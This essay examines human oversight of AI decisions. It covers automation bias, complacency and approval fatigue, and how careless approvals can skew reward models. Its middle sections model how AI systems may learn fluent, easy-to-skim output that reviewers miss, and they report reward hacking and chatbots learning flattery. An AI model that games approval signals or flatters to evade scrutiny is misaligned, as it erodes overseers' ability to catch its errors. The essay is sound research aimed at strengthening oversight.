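# Human oversight of AI decisions and the risk of approval without deliberation

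## What human oversight is, and how people choose an AI system's values

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is any arrangement by which a person can monitor, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Hospitals, welfare offices and software firms use it as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act includes a duty of oversight. The overseer's verdict decides the case at hand. If a developer also records verdicts and uses them to evaluate or train the system, the overseer helps to choose what the system will aim at next. The concern is that people give these verdicts without deliberation, meaning without first weighing the reasons for and against an output. They would then be choosing the system's values out of habit, without intending to.

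### A ranking of people who need housing

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does not have enough supported housing for all the homeless people who apply for it. Since August 2020, its Department of Human Services has used a statistical tool to help decide who gets housing first. The department's methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), classifies the tool as decision support. The tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely each applicant is to experience each of four events in the next twelve months if they remain unhoused: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and another episode of homelessness (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2026). According to the department's web page *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023, since updated), the county fitted a separate model for each event, using 18,008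 past assessments. The tool combines the four weighted probabilities into a whole number from 1 (lowest risk) to 10.

Suppose an official has to approve every placement before anyone receives keys, though the county's actual procedure may differ. The official sees a name, a score of 9 and a button.

Changing the weights can change who gets a flat, even when the predictions stay the same. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a tool averages the probabilities of two events. Applicant A has a 60% chance of a jail booking and a 10% chance of frequent emergency visits, while applicant B has a 10% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second. With equal weights, A averages 0.35 and B 0.30, so A gets the flat. If emergency visits count twice as much as jail bookings, A drops to about 0.27 and B rises to about 0.37, so B gets the flat instead. A test of each model's accuracy would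 give the same result for both versions, because only the standard for ranking outcomes as better or worse has changed.

"Value function" here means that standard. The term has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial from numerical rewards. There, a *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the *value function* is the total reward that the system can expect from a given situation onwards:

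V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

In this formula, s is the present situation, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over what might happen if the system keeps to its current rule for choosing actions. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward function of a housing system of this kind might deduct one point for every jail booking. Its value function in the technical sense would forecast the points still to come, given an applicant's present state and the current rule for assigning flats. People write the reward function, or supply the ratings from which developers build one, whereas the system estimates V from experience. The broad sense of "value function" is therefore closer to the reward function than to V. It also covers systems with no rewards at all, like the county's, where the values are contained in a list of four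 events and a set of weights.

### Where people do the choosing

People choose an AI system's values most plainly when they set its goal and thresholds. In Allegheny County, people set the threshold for "frequent use" at four emergency visits and chose a forecast period of twelve months. In the 2025 update, they also added a further spell of homelessness to the list of harms to predict. These choices are judgements about which harms should count towards getting a flat, even though they look like technical settings. A harm that doesn't appear in the county's records can raise an applicant's score only if it happens to coincide with one that does.

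People can make such choices without public debate. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort the unemployed into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the tool, found that the sorting criteria were set in the software rather than in law. Legislators had not discussed them, and the ministry repeatedly refused to disclose them.

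People also shape an AI system's values when they rate its output during training. The housing models learned from records of events, not from anyone's opinion of their output, so this example adds an assistant, running on a large language model, that summarises each file and recommends a placement. Developers commonly train such models on human feedback. Typically, raters pick the better of two drafts, and training then makes the model more likely to produce drafts like that one. If raters keep preferring smooth summaries to ones that dwell on a missing medical record, the model will produce smooth summaries, even if nobody writes that preference down or notices having it.

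People also approve an AI system's recommendations while using it. Each time the official accepts one, one applicant gets a flat and another waits. That approval settles only the one case if the office simply files it, but it becomes an approval signal if the vendor counts it as a success and tunes the assistant accordingly. An approval signal is an acceptance, rejection or rating that someone records and uses to evaluate or train a system. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that developers often evaluate agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) by task completion, user disapproval and similar signals. They argue that a tired overseer may approve quickly, and that if developers treat that approval as evidence of success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Their position paper reports no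 measurements of this loop.

Value-function selection is people's choice of a system's standard at any of these points. "Complacent value-function selection" is not an established term. Here it means that people settle the standard through goals, ratings or approvals given without deliberation. The fault is in how they choose, regardless of what they choose. For example, a manager who keeps the vendor's default weights to avoid a meeting about changing them commits this fault, but an official who reads fifty files and agrees with all fifty recommendations does not.

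### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

The official with the button is "in the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) say a person holds this position if no decision comes out without their contribution. They compare such a person to a gate. Someone "on the loop" is more like a switch, because the system issues decisions by default and the person can step in to prevent or change one. A small edit to the software can turn one role into the other. The official is a gate if the message on screen reads "Approve this placement", but a switch if it reads "this placement goes ahead tomorrow unless you object". Older scales of automation treat these arrangements as adjacent levels, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind, and the consequences of inattention support them. If the official falls asleep, nobody gets a flat under the first arrangement,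 while everyone the tool selected gets one under the second.

A person can also oversee a system by setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results, without looking at each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "over the loop", and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use a related label, "human-in-command". Baum and Laux describe a similar role, in which a person sets boundaries in advance but must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the boundaries. If nobody can revise them, setting them is ordinary design rather than oversight. In the housing office, whoever picks the four events and their weights has this role.

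According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approval of every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and becomes rubber-stamping as the volume grows. A person over the loop can cover any number of cases but learns late about harm in any one of them. The same work calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for an agent on a long task. That is an overstatement, since Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that repeatedly stop to ask for permission, though thoughtful approval of each action may well be impossible.

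Baum and Laux do not count a person who approves everything as an overseer. On their definition, an overseer has the preparation and the position to monitor a system and intervene, and clicking "approve" without judgement supplies neither. Mitchell and colleagues do count this person as an overseer, but one whom the design has failed. The broad definition at the start of this section includes both the prepared overseer and the person who approves everything, but Baum and Laux are right that a signature shows only that someone was present. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by judging oversight on whether harms become rarer and less severe. It also divides the work into several layers. An official can correct a single output in real time, a developer can retrain the system after looking across many outputs, such as a month of placements, for patterns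 that may not show in any single file, and a compliance officer can enforce legal and contractual duties.

### How checking fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows that it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong, even though they could see the images themselves.

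Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. EDPS recounts that investigators found the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. If she had learned from uneventful driving that she could look away, this was complacency. Because she was not watching the road, she never weighed bad advice against what she could see.

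Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that occurs when a person must answer many approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues find it among people who use AI agents. Users keep approving the agent's prompts so that the work can continue, and after a while they stop reading them closely.

These failures often occur together, but they have different causes. An official can show automation bias on the very first case. Complacency develops after a run of good results, while fatigue comes from working through many cases and can affect even an official who distrusts the tool. A rest break might therefore reduce fatigue but do nothing for someone who believes the score must be more reliable than their own judgment.

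People sometimes approve a computer's decision without examining it for reasons that have little to do with attention. Polish clerks could accept or refuse the computer's profile, and the tool's designers at first meant it to be advisory, as the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch reports in *Poland*. Yet EDPS describes excessive workloads, inadequate training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A better screen will not change the decisions of clerks who approve profiles in obedience to a manager.

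### What the concern requires

The concern holds only if people check less than they should, errors get through as a result, and the approvals shape what the system does later.

The word "should" makes the first claim difficult to assess. A reviewer who checks a tool less often when it is nearly always right may be using their time sensibly. How much checking is sensible depends on the effort a check takes, the chance of an error and the harm it would do, and a formal model can relate these quantities. Short review times and high acceptance rates are therefore reasons to suspect inadequate review, but they do not prove it.

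To show that errors get past review, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. They can create these with a planted-error test, which inserts a known error into the work a reviewer is checking to see whether the reviewer catches it. They also need a comparison with careful review, because a careful reviewer might have missed the same error. Value choices are harder to test because no record can show whether a jail booking ought to weigh more than a run of emergency visits. The best available standard is probably whether the same people would have given a different verdict if they had had time and the reasons on both sides before them.

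The claim about later behaviour can be false even if the other two are true. If nobody uses the official's approvals to train the assistant, careless approval still gives flats to the wrong people, but it doesn't change the assistant's standard. Training on the approvals alone isn't enough to change it either. Random mistakes would mostly add noise to the training signal, whereas a consistent preference for whatever reads smoothly would shift that signal.

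Distrusting correct advice is also a failure of oversight, so telling the official to be more suspicious would not solve the problem. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that people often fail to override wrong suggestions, and that users with long experience in a field can distrust AI outputs too much. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, traces both errors partly to tools that present a recommendation and then a justification for it. In the most demanding aim Gaube and colleagues set for oversight, people intervene on faulty outputs and leave sound ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either would separately. An official who overrules a sound ranking on a hunch gives the flat to someone who needed it less. If the vendor logs that refusal as feedback, it adds an error to the information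 used for the next version of the system, just as a careless approval would.

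## Why reviewers stop checking, and what their approvals then teach a system

By the early 1980s, computers ran process plants and did much of the flying of aircraft, while people monitored them. Much of the theory of careless approval comes from that period. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the remaining person's work harder, even when the designer meant to do without that person. Mitchell and colleagues still build on her argument.

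### Supervising a machine that usually works

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may have little to do with one another, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators do them. Operators still have to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call a more experienced colleague.

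Taking over is hard for a person who has mostly been watching. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a former expert may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and those who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to learn it. An operator who has to respond to a sudden alarm can't do that. The alarm also usually means that something is wrong, so the job calls for more skill than usual when the operator is out of practice. Bainbridge suspected that this problem was hidden in the plants of her day because former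 manual operators were monitoring them, and that the next generation would not have the same skills.

Bainbridge concluded from experiments by Mackworth (1950) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, since people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

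The owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, even an operator who never lost concentration could not check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should decide that if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task".

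Some of her advice would reduce efficiency. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she argues, the computer has to make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can regain control of the process. And she expects the most successful systems to require the most spending on training, since their operators get so little experience from ordinary work.

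Mackworth's result concerns a display on which almost nothing happens, whereas an official who approves housing placements has a steady supply of files and only the errors are rare. The half-hour limit therefore can't simply be applied to approval work. The point about the impossible task applies better. If an office buys a ranking tool because its staff cannot predict jail bookings from a file, they also cannot tell from the file whether a score of 9 should have been a 6. They can still ask whether jail bookings ought to count for so much, but a screen with a name, a score and a button doesn't prompt them to.

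### Where the attention goes

Bainbridge observed that operators stop monitoring effectively once a system has run acceptably for a long time. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, and explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

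Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. Like complacency, it affects both experts and novices, and it can affect teams. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevent it. That conclusion covers only what experimenters had tried by 2010, but it suggests that a manual telling staff to stay alert is a poor safeguard. The review also concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. The two terms are still useful for describing what went wrong in a particular case, even if the underlying processes are partly the same.

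On this account, complacent reviewers have turned their attention to something else, often to work that seems to need it more, and need not be lazy. An official with forty files and a tool that has been right all month will probably answer a ringing phone rather than read the next file carefully, though the same official might read it carefully on a quiet afternoon. Telling the official to be more careful doesn't give them any more attention, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on AI systems that write software, objects that such advice "treats attention as a personality trait". It describes a reviewer who skims a code change as weighing effort against benefit, since reading every branch and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve".

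### When a check is worth the reviewer's while

A simple model makes that decision explicit. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the share of outputs that contain an error, d the chance that a check finds an error that is there, L the loss the reviewer bears when an error gets through, and c the cost to the reviewer of one check. On average, a check saves the reviewer p × d × L, so checking pays when

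p × d × L > c

Suppose d is 0.8, L is $500 and c is $2. If 2% of outputs contain errors, a check is worth $8 to the reviewer, so the reviewer checks. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check is worth exactly $2. Below that rate it is worth less than it costs, even though the reviewer's character and skill have not changed.

The people affected may have much more to lose than the reviewer. Suppose an error costs an applicant $50,000. With an error rate of 0.2%, a check is worth 80 cents to the reviewer and $80 to the applicants. A reviewer who considers only their own losses skips a $2 check worth forty times as much to the applicants. If the reviewer bore the whole loss, checking would be worthwhile until errors became rarer than one in 20,000.

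A similar problem arises when a person can either accept an AI's answer or work it out alone. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives the condition under which accepting is rational, and finds that accepting can be rational because it saves effort, even when the person would be more likely than the AI to get the answer right. The person in that model knows how accurate both are, so misplaced trust doesn't explain the choice.

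An employer could try to restore checking by making errors more expensive for the reviewer. With the same numbers, L would have to exceed $1,250 at an error rate of 0.2%, and $12,500 at 0.02%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this difficulty is general. In its model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into correcting an AI's output, and the employer pays according to the accuracy of the finished work. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the worker is indifferent to risk, then as the AI's error rate p falls, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate accuracy-based rules can slow that growth, but the payment still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

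The proof extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two Wharton professors who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, concludes that an organisation may reasonably prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends systems with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look.

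Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. In the simple model, an employer might plant an error in 1% of files and pay $500 for each one the reviewer finds. A check would then be worth $4 to the reviewer even if the system made no errors of its own. Bainbridge had rejected a similar idea because she thought operators who saw the computer fail more often would stop trusting it. Yin and colleagues assume that workers know how often errors are planted and adjust their effort exactly, while Bainbridge was thinking of people who react to the failures they see. If she is right, a reviewer who keeps finding planted errors may start rejecting sound rankings too.

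### Whether less checking means worse results

A defender of automation can reasonably reply that an accurate system with an idle reviewer can do less harm than a less accurate system with a diligent one. A system that errs in 0.2% of cases lets through two errors per thousand if nobody checks, compared with four per thousand for a system that errs in 2% of cases and has a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors. Leaving the more accurate system unchecked also saves the work of a thousand checks.

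Results don't necessarily improve steadily as the system becomes more accurate. At an error rate of 0.6%, the reviewer in the model still checks, and 1.2 errors per thousand decisions get through. At 0.4%, the reviewer has stopped checking, and four per thousand get through, more than three times as many. The system's error rate would have to fall to 0.12% before the office made as few mistakes as it did when the reviewer was checking.

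That jump occurs because the reviewer either checks fully or not at all. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead lets the worker choose how many minutes to spend checking, with the chance of finding an error rising quickly at first and then more slowly. As errors become rarer, the worker spends less time checking, so the error rate in the finished work stays the same. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to clean up after if it gets through. About 0.85% of the finished work contains an error whether the system errs in 30% of cases or 2%, though a better system makes the work faster. The worker stops checking once the system's own error rate drops below 0.85%, and from then on improvements in the system improve the finished work. This worker counts all the clean-up time, including other people's. A reviewer who counts only personal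 losses will stop checking sooner and let more errors through.

Both models depend on the error rate the reviewer expects. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes per task but cause a net loss of 33.5 minutes once later repairs are counted. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Lijo acknowledges that this result is not direct evidence about people, but cites some human evidence for the broader idea from an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which people weighed the effort of checking against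 the stakes.

The defender also compares two errors with four as if every error were equally bad. Suppose the older system makes small mistakes that cost $500 each, while the newer one makes rare mistakes that cost $50,000 each. The older system's missed errors would then cost an average of $2 per case with checking, while the newer system's would average $100 per case without it.

Errors can also share a cause. An error rate of 0.2% in 10,000 files could come from twenty unrelated mistakes or from one broken data feed that spoils the files of twenty people from the same shelter. A check that uncovers the broken feed might allow all twenty files to be corrected, which makes it worth up to twenty times what the simple formula suggests. Several offices that use the same tool may make the same mistake, so their agreement would be no reassurance.

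The reply is weakest when the system changes after people have stopped looking. An update might raise the error rate from 0.2% to 3%. Thirty errors per thousand would then get through, compared with six if people were still checking, and reviewers who no longer check would have no quick way to find out. It also takes a lot of work to know that it is safe to stop. Lijo estimates how much using a standard statistical result. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold, a person needs roughly three divided by that threshold in audits, with no errors found. For the 0.5% threshold in the simple model, that means about 600 thorough audits. An official who has come to trust a tool over a few good months has probably not done this, and the count should arguably start again after a major update.

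### What an approval records

A missed error can do further harm when the reviewer's verdict is used as an approval signal. Suppose a reviewer pays attention with probability a and otherwise approves without reading. When paying attention, the reviewer rejects 80% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones (these numbers are also invented). The reviewer therefore approves a good output with probability 1 − 0.1a and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.8a.

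At full attention (a = 1), the reviewer approves 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, so a good output is 4.5 times as likely to be approved as a bad one. At a = 0.1, the reviewer approves 99% of good outputs and 92% of bad ones, and a good output is only 1.08 times as likely to be approved. The overall approval rate rises as attention falls, and a developer tracking it might mistake the rise for an improvement in the system.

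Rejections remain more informative than approvals. This reviewer never rejects an output without reading it, so a bad output is always eight times as likely to be rejected as a good one. The rejection rates are 80% and 10% at full attention, and 8% and 1% at a = 0.1, so inattention leaves far fewer rejections to learn from. If inattention affected all outputs equally, a developer with enough verdicts could still tell good outputs from bad ones.

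The problem is more serious when the output itself affects how closely people read it. Suppose the reviewer's attention falls to 0.1 for fluent outputs and stays at 0.9 for plain ones.

| Style of output | Attention | Approval rate if good | Approval rate if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.1 | 99% | 92% |
| Plain | 0.9 | 91% | 28% |

The reviewer now approves bad fluent outputs slightly more often than good plain ones. This reversal occurs only if attention to fluent outputs is less than an eighth of attention to plain ones. If attention to fluent outputs were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the reviewer would approve only 84% of the bad ones. Even then, approvals would be a poor guide to what the developer needs to fix. Correcting the error in a bad plain output raises its chance of approval from 28% to 91%. Rewriting the output fluently without correcting the error raises it to 92%, or to 84%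 if attention to fluent outputs is 0.2. In the original example, correcting a text that is already fluent adds only seven percentage points.

### How the wrong output gets the higher score

Developers often fit a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict people's verdicts, and use its scores to train the main system. The simplest version gives each kind of output a score r, such that the predicted chance of approval is

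σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^−r)

With enough data, r settles at the logarithm of the approval rate divided by the rejection rate. The scores in the example are 4.60 for good fluent outputs, 2.44 for bad fluent ones, 2.31 for good plain ones and −0.94 for bad plain ones. Training that raises the score would therefore favour a fluent mistake over a plain correct answer. With a few hundred verdicts, chance could easily obscure the small difference between 2.44 and 2.31. Millions of verdicts would let the developer measure the difference precisely but would not correct the ranking.

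Many developers use comparisons instead. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets the chance that a rater chooses output i over output j at σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where r is an output's score and σ is the logistic function. To get comparisons from approvals, a developer could pair a bad fluent output with a good plain one for the same task and keep the pairs in which the reviewer approved only one. The reviewer would have approved the bad output in about 53% of those pairs, and the fitted model would again score it 0.13 higher.

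Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies the same problem for raters who compare two outputs directly. In that model, the log-odds of a rater's choice between a pair z are

ℓ = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after proper deliberation, β measures how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and η covers defaults such as a preference for familiar formats. A vote near 50–50 can mean that the outputs are about equally good, or that one is much worse but its fault is hard to see. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in value.

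If raters pay equal attention to every pair, inattention doesn't change the ranking, because it shrinks all the differences by the same factor. Unequal attention can reverse the ranking, even when a majority of raters chooses correctly on every pair. Suppose raters compare three summaries, where A is the best and C the worst, and each pair receives 100 votes. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45. B beats C by 75 to 25, because B and C have the same layout and the omission in C stands out. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the summaries by total wins. B has 120 and A has 110, so B ranks first even though A is better. Xing builds a case of this kind and proves that votes alone generally cannot separate value from attention and defaults. In this model, if attention falls to a tenth, a developer also needs about a hundred times as many votes to learn which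 of two outputs is better.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. The votes contained patterns that no single set of scores could reproduce and that were too large to be sampling noise. Uneven attention would produce these patterns, but so might voters who want different things from a chatbot, which makes them weak evidence for the theory. In data on perceptual comparisons, response times carried information about how much two options differed that single votes did not. This suggests that developers could recover some of the information missing from approvals by recording how long reviewers take.

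Developers train systems on users' reactions. Han and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict positive reactions in a live product, according to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They reported a gain with real users but also pressure towards reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

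*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of a chatbot already in public use. The developers found that a model of users' thumbs-up clicks agreed well with their usual preference model, but decided that it was unsuitable as a direct target for training. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then reacted to the final answer, so the model scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the model learned to favour flattery, a fault that OpenAI had already found in ChatGPT. A housing assistant trained on such scores might learn to stop asking about missing medical records. These problems came from the timing of the clicks, and nothing in the account suggests that the users were tired or complacent. Approvals can therefore carry an unintended standard into training,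 but developers can notice this and limit their use of the signal, as these did.

### The proposed feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which approvals from tired overseers teach agents to produce output that is easy to skim. Overseers would then scrutinise that output even less, making their next approvals even less informative.

This outcome can arise without any developer wanting it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it can happen whenever what developers measure, such as approval, differs from what they want, such as correct actions that someone has examined properly. In the housing office, the assistant's standard could drift from "find the person who most needs this flat" towards "write a recommendation that an official will accept".

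The approval model gives a rough estimate of the damage to expect. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of the four kinds of output in the table, keeps those the reviewer approves, and trains the next version to produce each kind in the proportions that remain. With a fully attentive reviewer, the share of bad outputs falls from 50% to 18% after one round and to about 1% after three. If the reviewer's attention depends on style, the share falls to 39% after one round and is still 25% after ten. By then almost all the bad outputs are fluent ones, which this reviewer is least likely to catch.

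In this example the system still improves, but much more slowly. If the reviewer stopped checking entirely, they would approve everything and the system would stop improving. It would get worse only if making its output more fluent also made it less accurate, for instance if a summary read smoothly because it didn't mention the missing medical record. That is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues' argument doesn't establish how often it happens.

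They call the loop "potential", and it is best treated as a hypothesis. Parasuraman and Manzey's review supports the claim that attention shifts away from automated tasks, and the chatbot developers' experience supports the claim that approvals can mislead training. Neither includes a case where a system trained on tired reviewers' approvals and then produced outputs that made the next reviewers less careful.

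Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will learn to work with agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They add that agents may change faster than people can adapt. Their reply is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

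Another objection is that people can give low ratings to outputs that discourage careful review. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they will, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these make them less sceptical. The researchers would accept training on preferences if developers also audited the approvals against independent measures of review quality. They add that developers are moving towards AI-generated feedback, which makes human feedback a less reliable corrective. But this trend weakens the feedback loop they describe, since human approvals can do less harm in training if developers use fewer of them.

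To detect the loop, Mitchell and colleagues suggest running planted-error tests and tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows more signs of fatigue. A correlation between style and fatigue would be hard to interpret by itself, because people are more tired late in the day and may be doing different work then than in the morning.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give reviewers the same outputs with the same planted errors, randomly assigning fluent or plain wording. If reviewers caught as many errors in the fluent versions as in the plain ones, there would be little reason to think that fluency lowers their attention. The researchers could then train one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired reviewers, and ask new reviewers to check both copies' work on tasks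 with known answers. If the loop is real, the new reviewers should miss a larger share of the errors made by the copy trained on tired reviewers' approvals, and another round of training should widen the gap. If they caught the same share from both copies, that would be evidence against the claim about training, even if the tired reviewers had checked poorly.

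## The arguments for augmenting human reasoning and for replacing it

When people stop reading a reliable system's output before approving it, an institution can augment their reasoning with tools that help them think, or replace it by letting the system decide without their approval. Researchers debated versions of this choice long before developers trained systems on human approvals.

Allocating a donor liver is a good test case because the decision is urgent and one patient must go without. Suppose two patients match the liver, and a system estimates how many of the next five years each would live, on average, with and without the transplant.

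| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Omar | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

Ruth gets the liver if the hospital treats whoever is likely to die soonest, but Omar gets it if the hospital tries to gain the most years of life. The survival estimates are factual, so experience with similar patients can show that they are wrong, although nobody ever sees how long the same patient would have lived both with and without a transplant. The choice between the two rules is a question of value, which follow-up studies can't settle.

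### From Licklider to Weizenbaum

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported from an informal study of his own working day that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements so that he could compare them. He also found that, to an embarrassing extent, he chose problems according to whether the clerical work was feasible.

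Licklider proposed a partnership in which the computer would take over that work. It would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and display the results. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare events for which the program had no routine. He contrasted this with the arrangement Bainbridge later criticised, in which operators do whatever engineers have failed to automate. He wrote that those operators were there "more to help than to be helped". A surgeon who merely confirms the computer's choice of patient is in much the same position.

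Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most tasks, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He guessed that the partnership would be useful for about 15 years, but said it might be 10 or 500. Because his argument rests mainly on what people and machines are each good at, it weakens as machines improve.

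In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) set out a research programme for augmentation. In a version published the following year, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, he defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. His example was an imaginary writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts with the sweep of a stylus. People who could rearrange drafts so easily would try more complicated lines of thought, and many of their other working habits would change too.

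By the same reasoning, a ranked list of patients can change what a surgeon reads and practises, even if the surgeon still makes the final decision. Engelbart also counted better comprehension and better solutions as separate gains, and a surgeon who approves a correct ranking without understanding it gets only the better solution.

In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a chatbot that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it, which led him to ask whether computers should replace human judgement. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, a study of his work, he concluded that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but "ought not be given such tasks". Even when they reach correct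 decisions, he argued, they do so on bases that no human being should accept.

This claim could hold even if machines became very capable. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, which answered a hostile review by one of the founders of AI, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could attain. He thought that intelligence would still be alien to some human concerns, because a computer learns about the world through different experience. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that machine therapy would encourage patients to see themselves as objects.

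A longer quotation in *Judging Computation* shows that Weizenbaum's second reason was that nobody at the time knew how to make computers wise. Learning how to do so could remove that reason, but not his objection to the basis of the decision. That objection is weak for estimating Omar's survival, since a surgeon would also use blood tests and statistics. It is stronger if the machine also decides that Omar's extra years matter more than Ruth's urgency.

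### Tools that stop short of a conclusion

Koon applies the augmentation tradition to current AI. He expects three factors to lead people to accept AI recommendations without objecting. First, life is changing faster and becoming more complex. Second, AI is getting better at solving problems while human cognition remains biologically limited. Third, black-box models can base recommendations on reasoning that people may not understand or challenge.

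Acquiescence may then reinforce itself. If a system beats people on one narrow measure, managers have a reason to rely on it more, and decisions stop taking account of anything outside that measure. Eventually nobody may be able to measure what those decisions neglect. For example, a hospital that judged its allocation system only by years of life gained would have no count of the patients who had stopped trusting the waiting list.

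Koon proposes six principles for tools that would resist this:

| Principle | What the tool should do | Example with the liver |
|---|---|---|
| Ergonomic | Fit people's limited working memory, their mix of intuition and analysis, and emotions such as regret | Group dozens of test results under a few familiar clinical concepts |
| Pre-conclusive | Support the person's reasoning but leave the conclusion to them | Show evidence about both patients without recommending either |
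| Directable | Let the person decide where, when and how AI contributes | Answer a question about infection risk and nothing else |
| Exploratory | Let the person try out different assumptions | Show Omar's prospects if he has no carer at home |
| Enhancing | Prompt the person to reason better | Ask what fact would change the surgeon's mind |
| Integrated | Let person and AI work on the same task in turns, each improving the other's work | Recalculate after the surgeon corrects an assumption |

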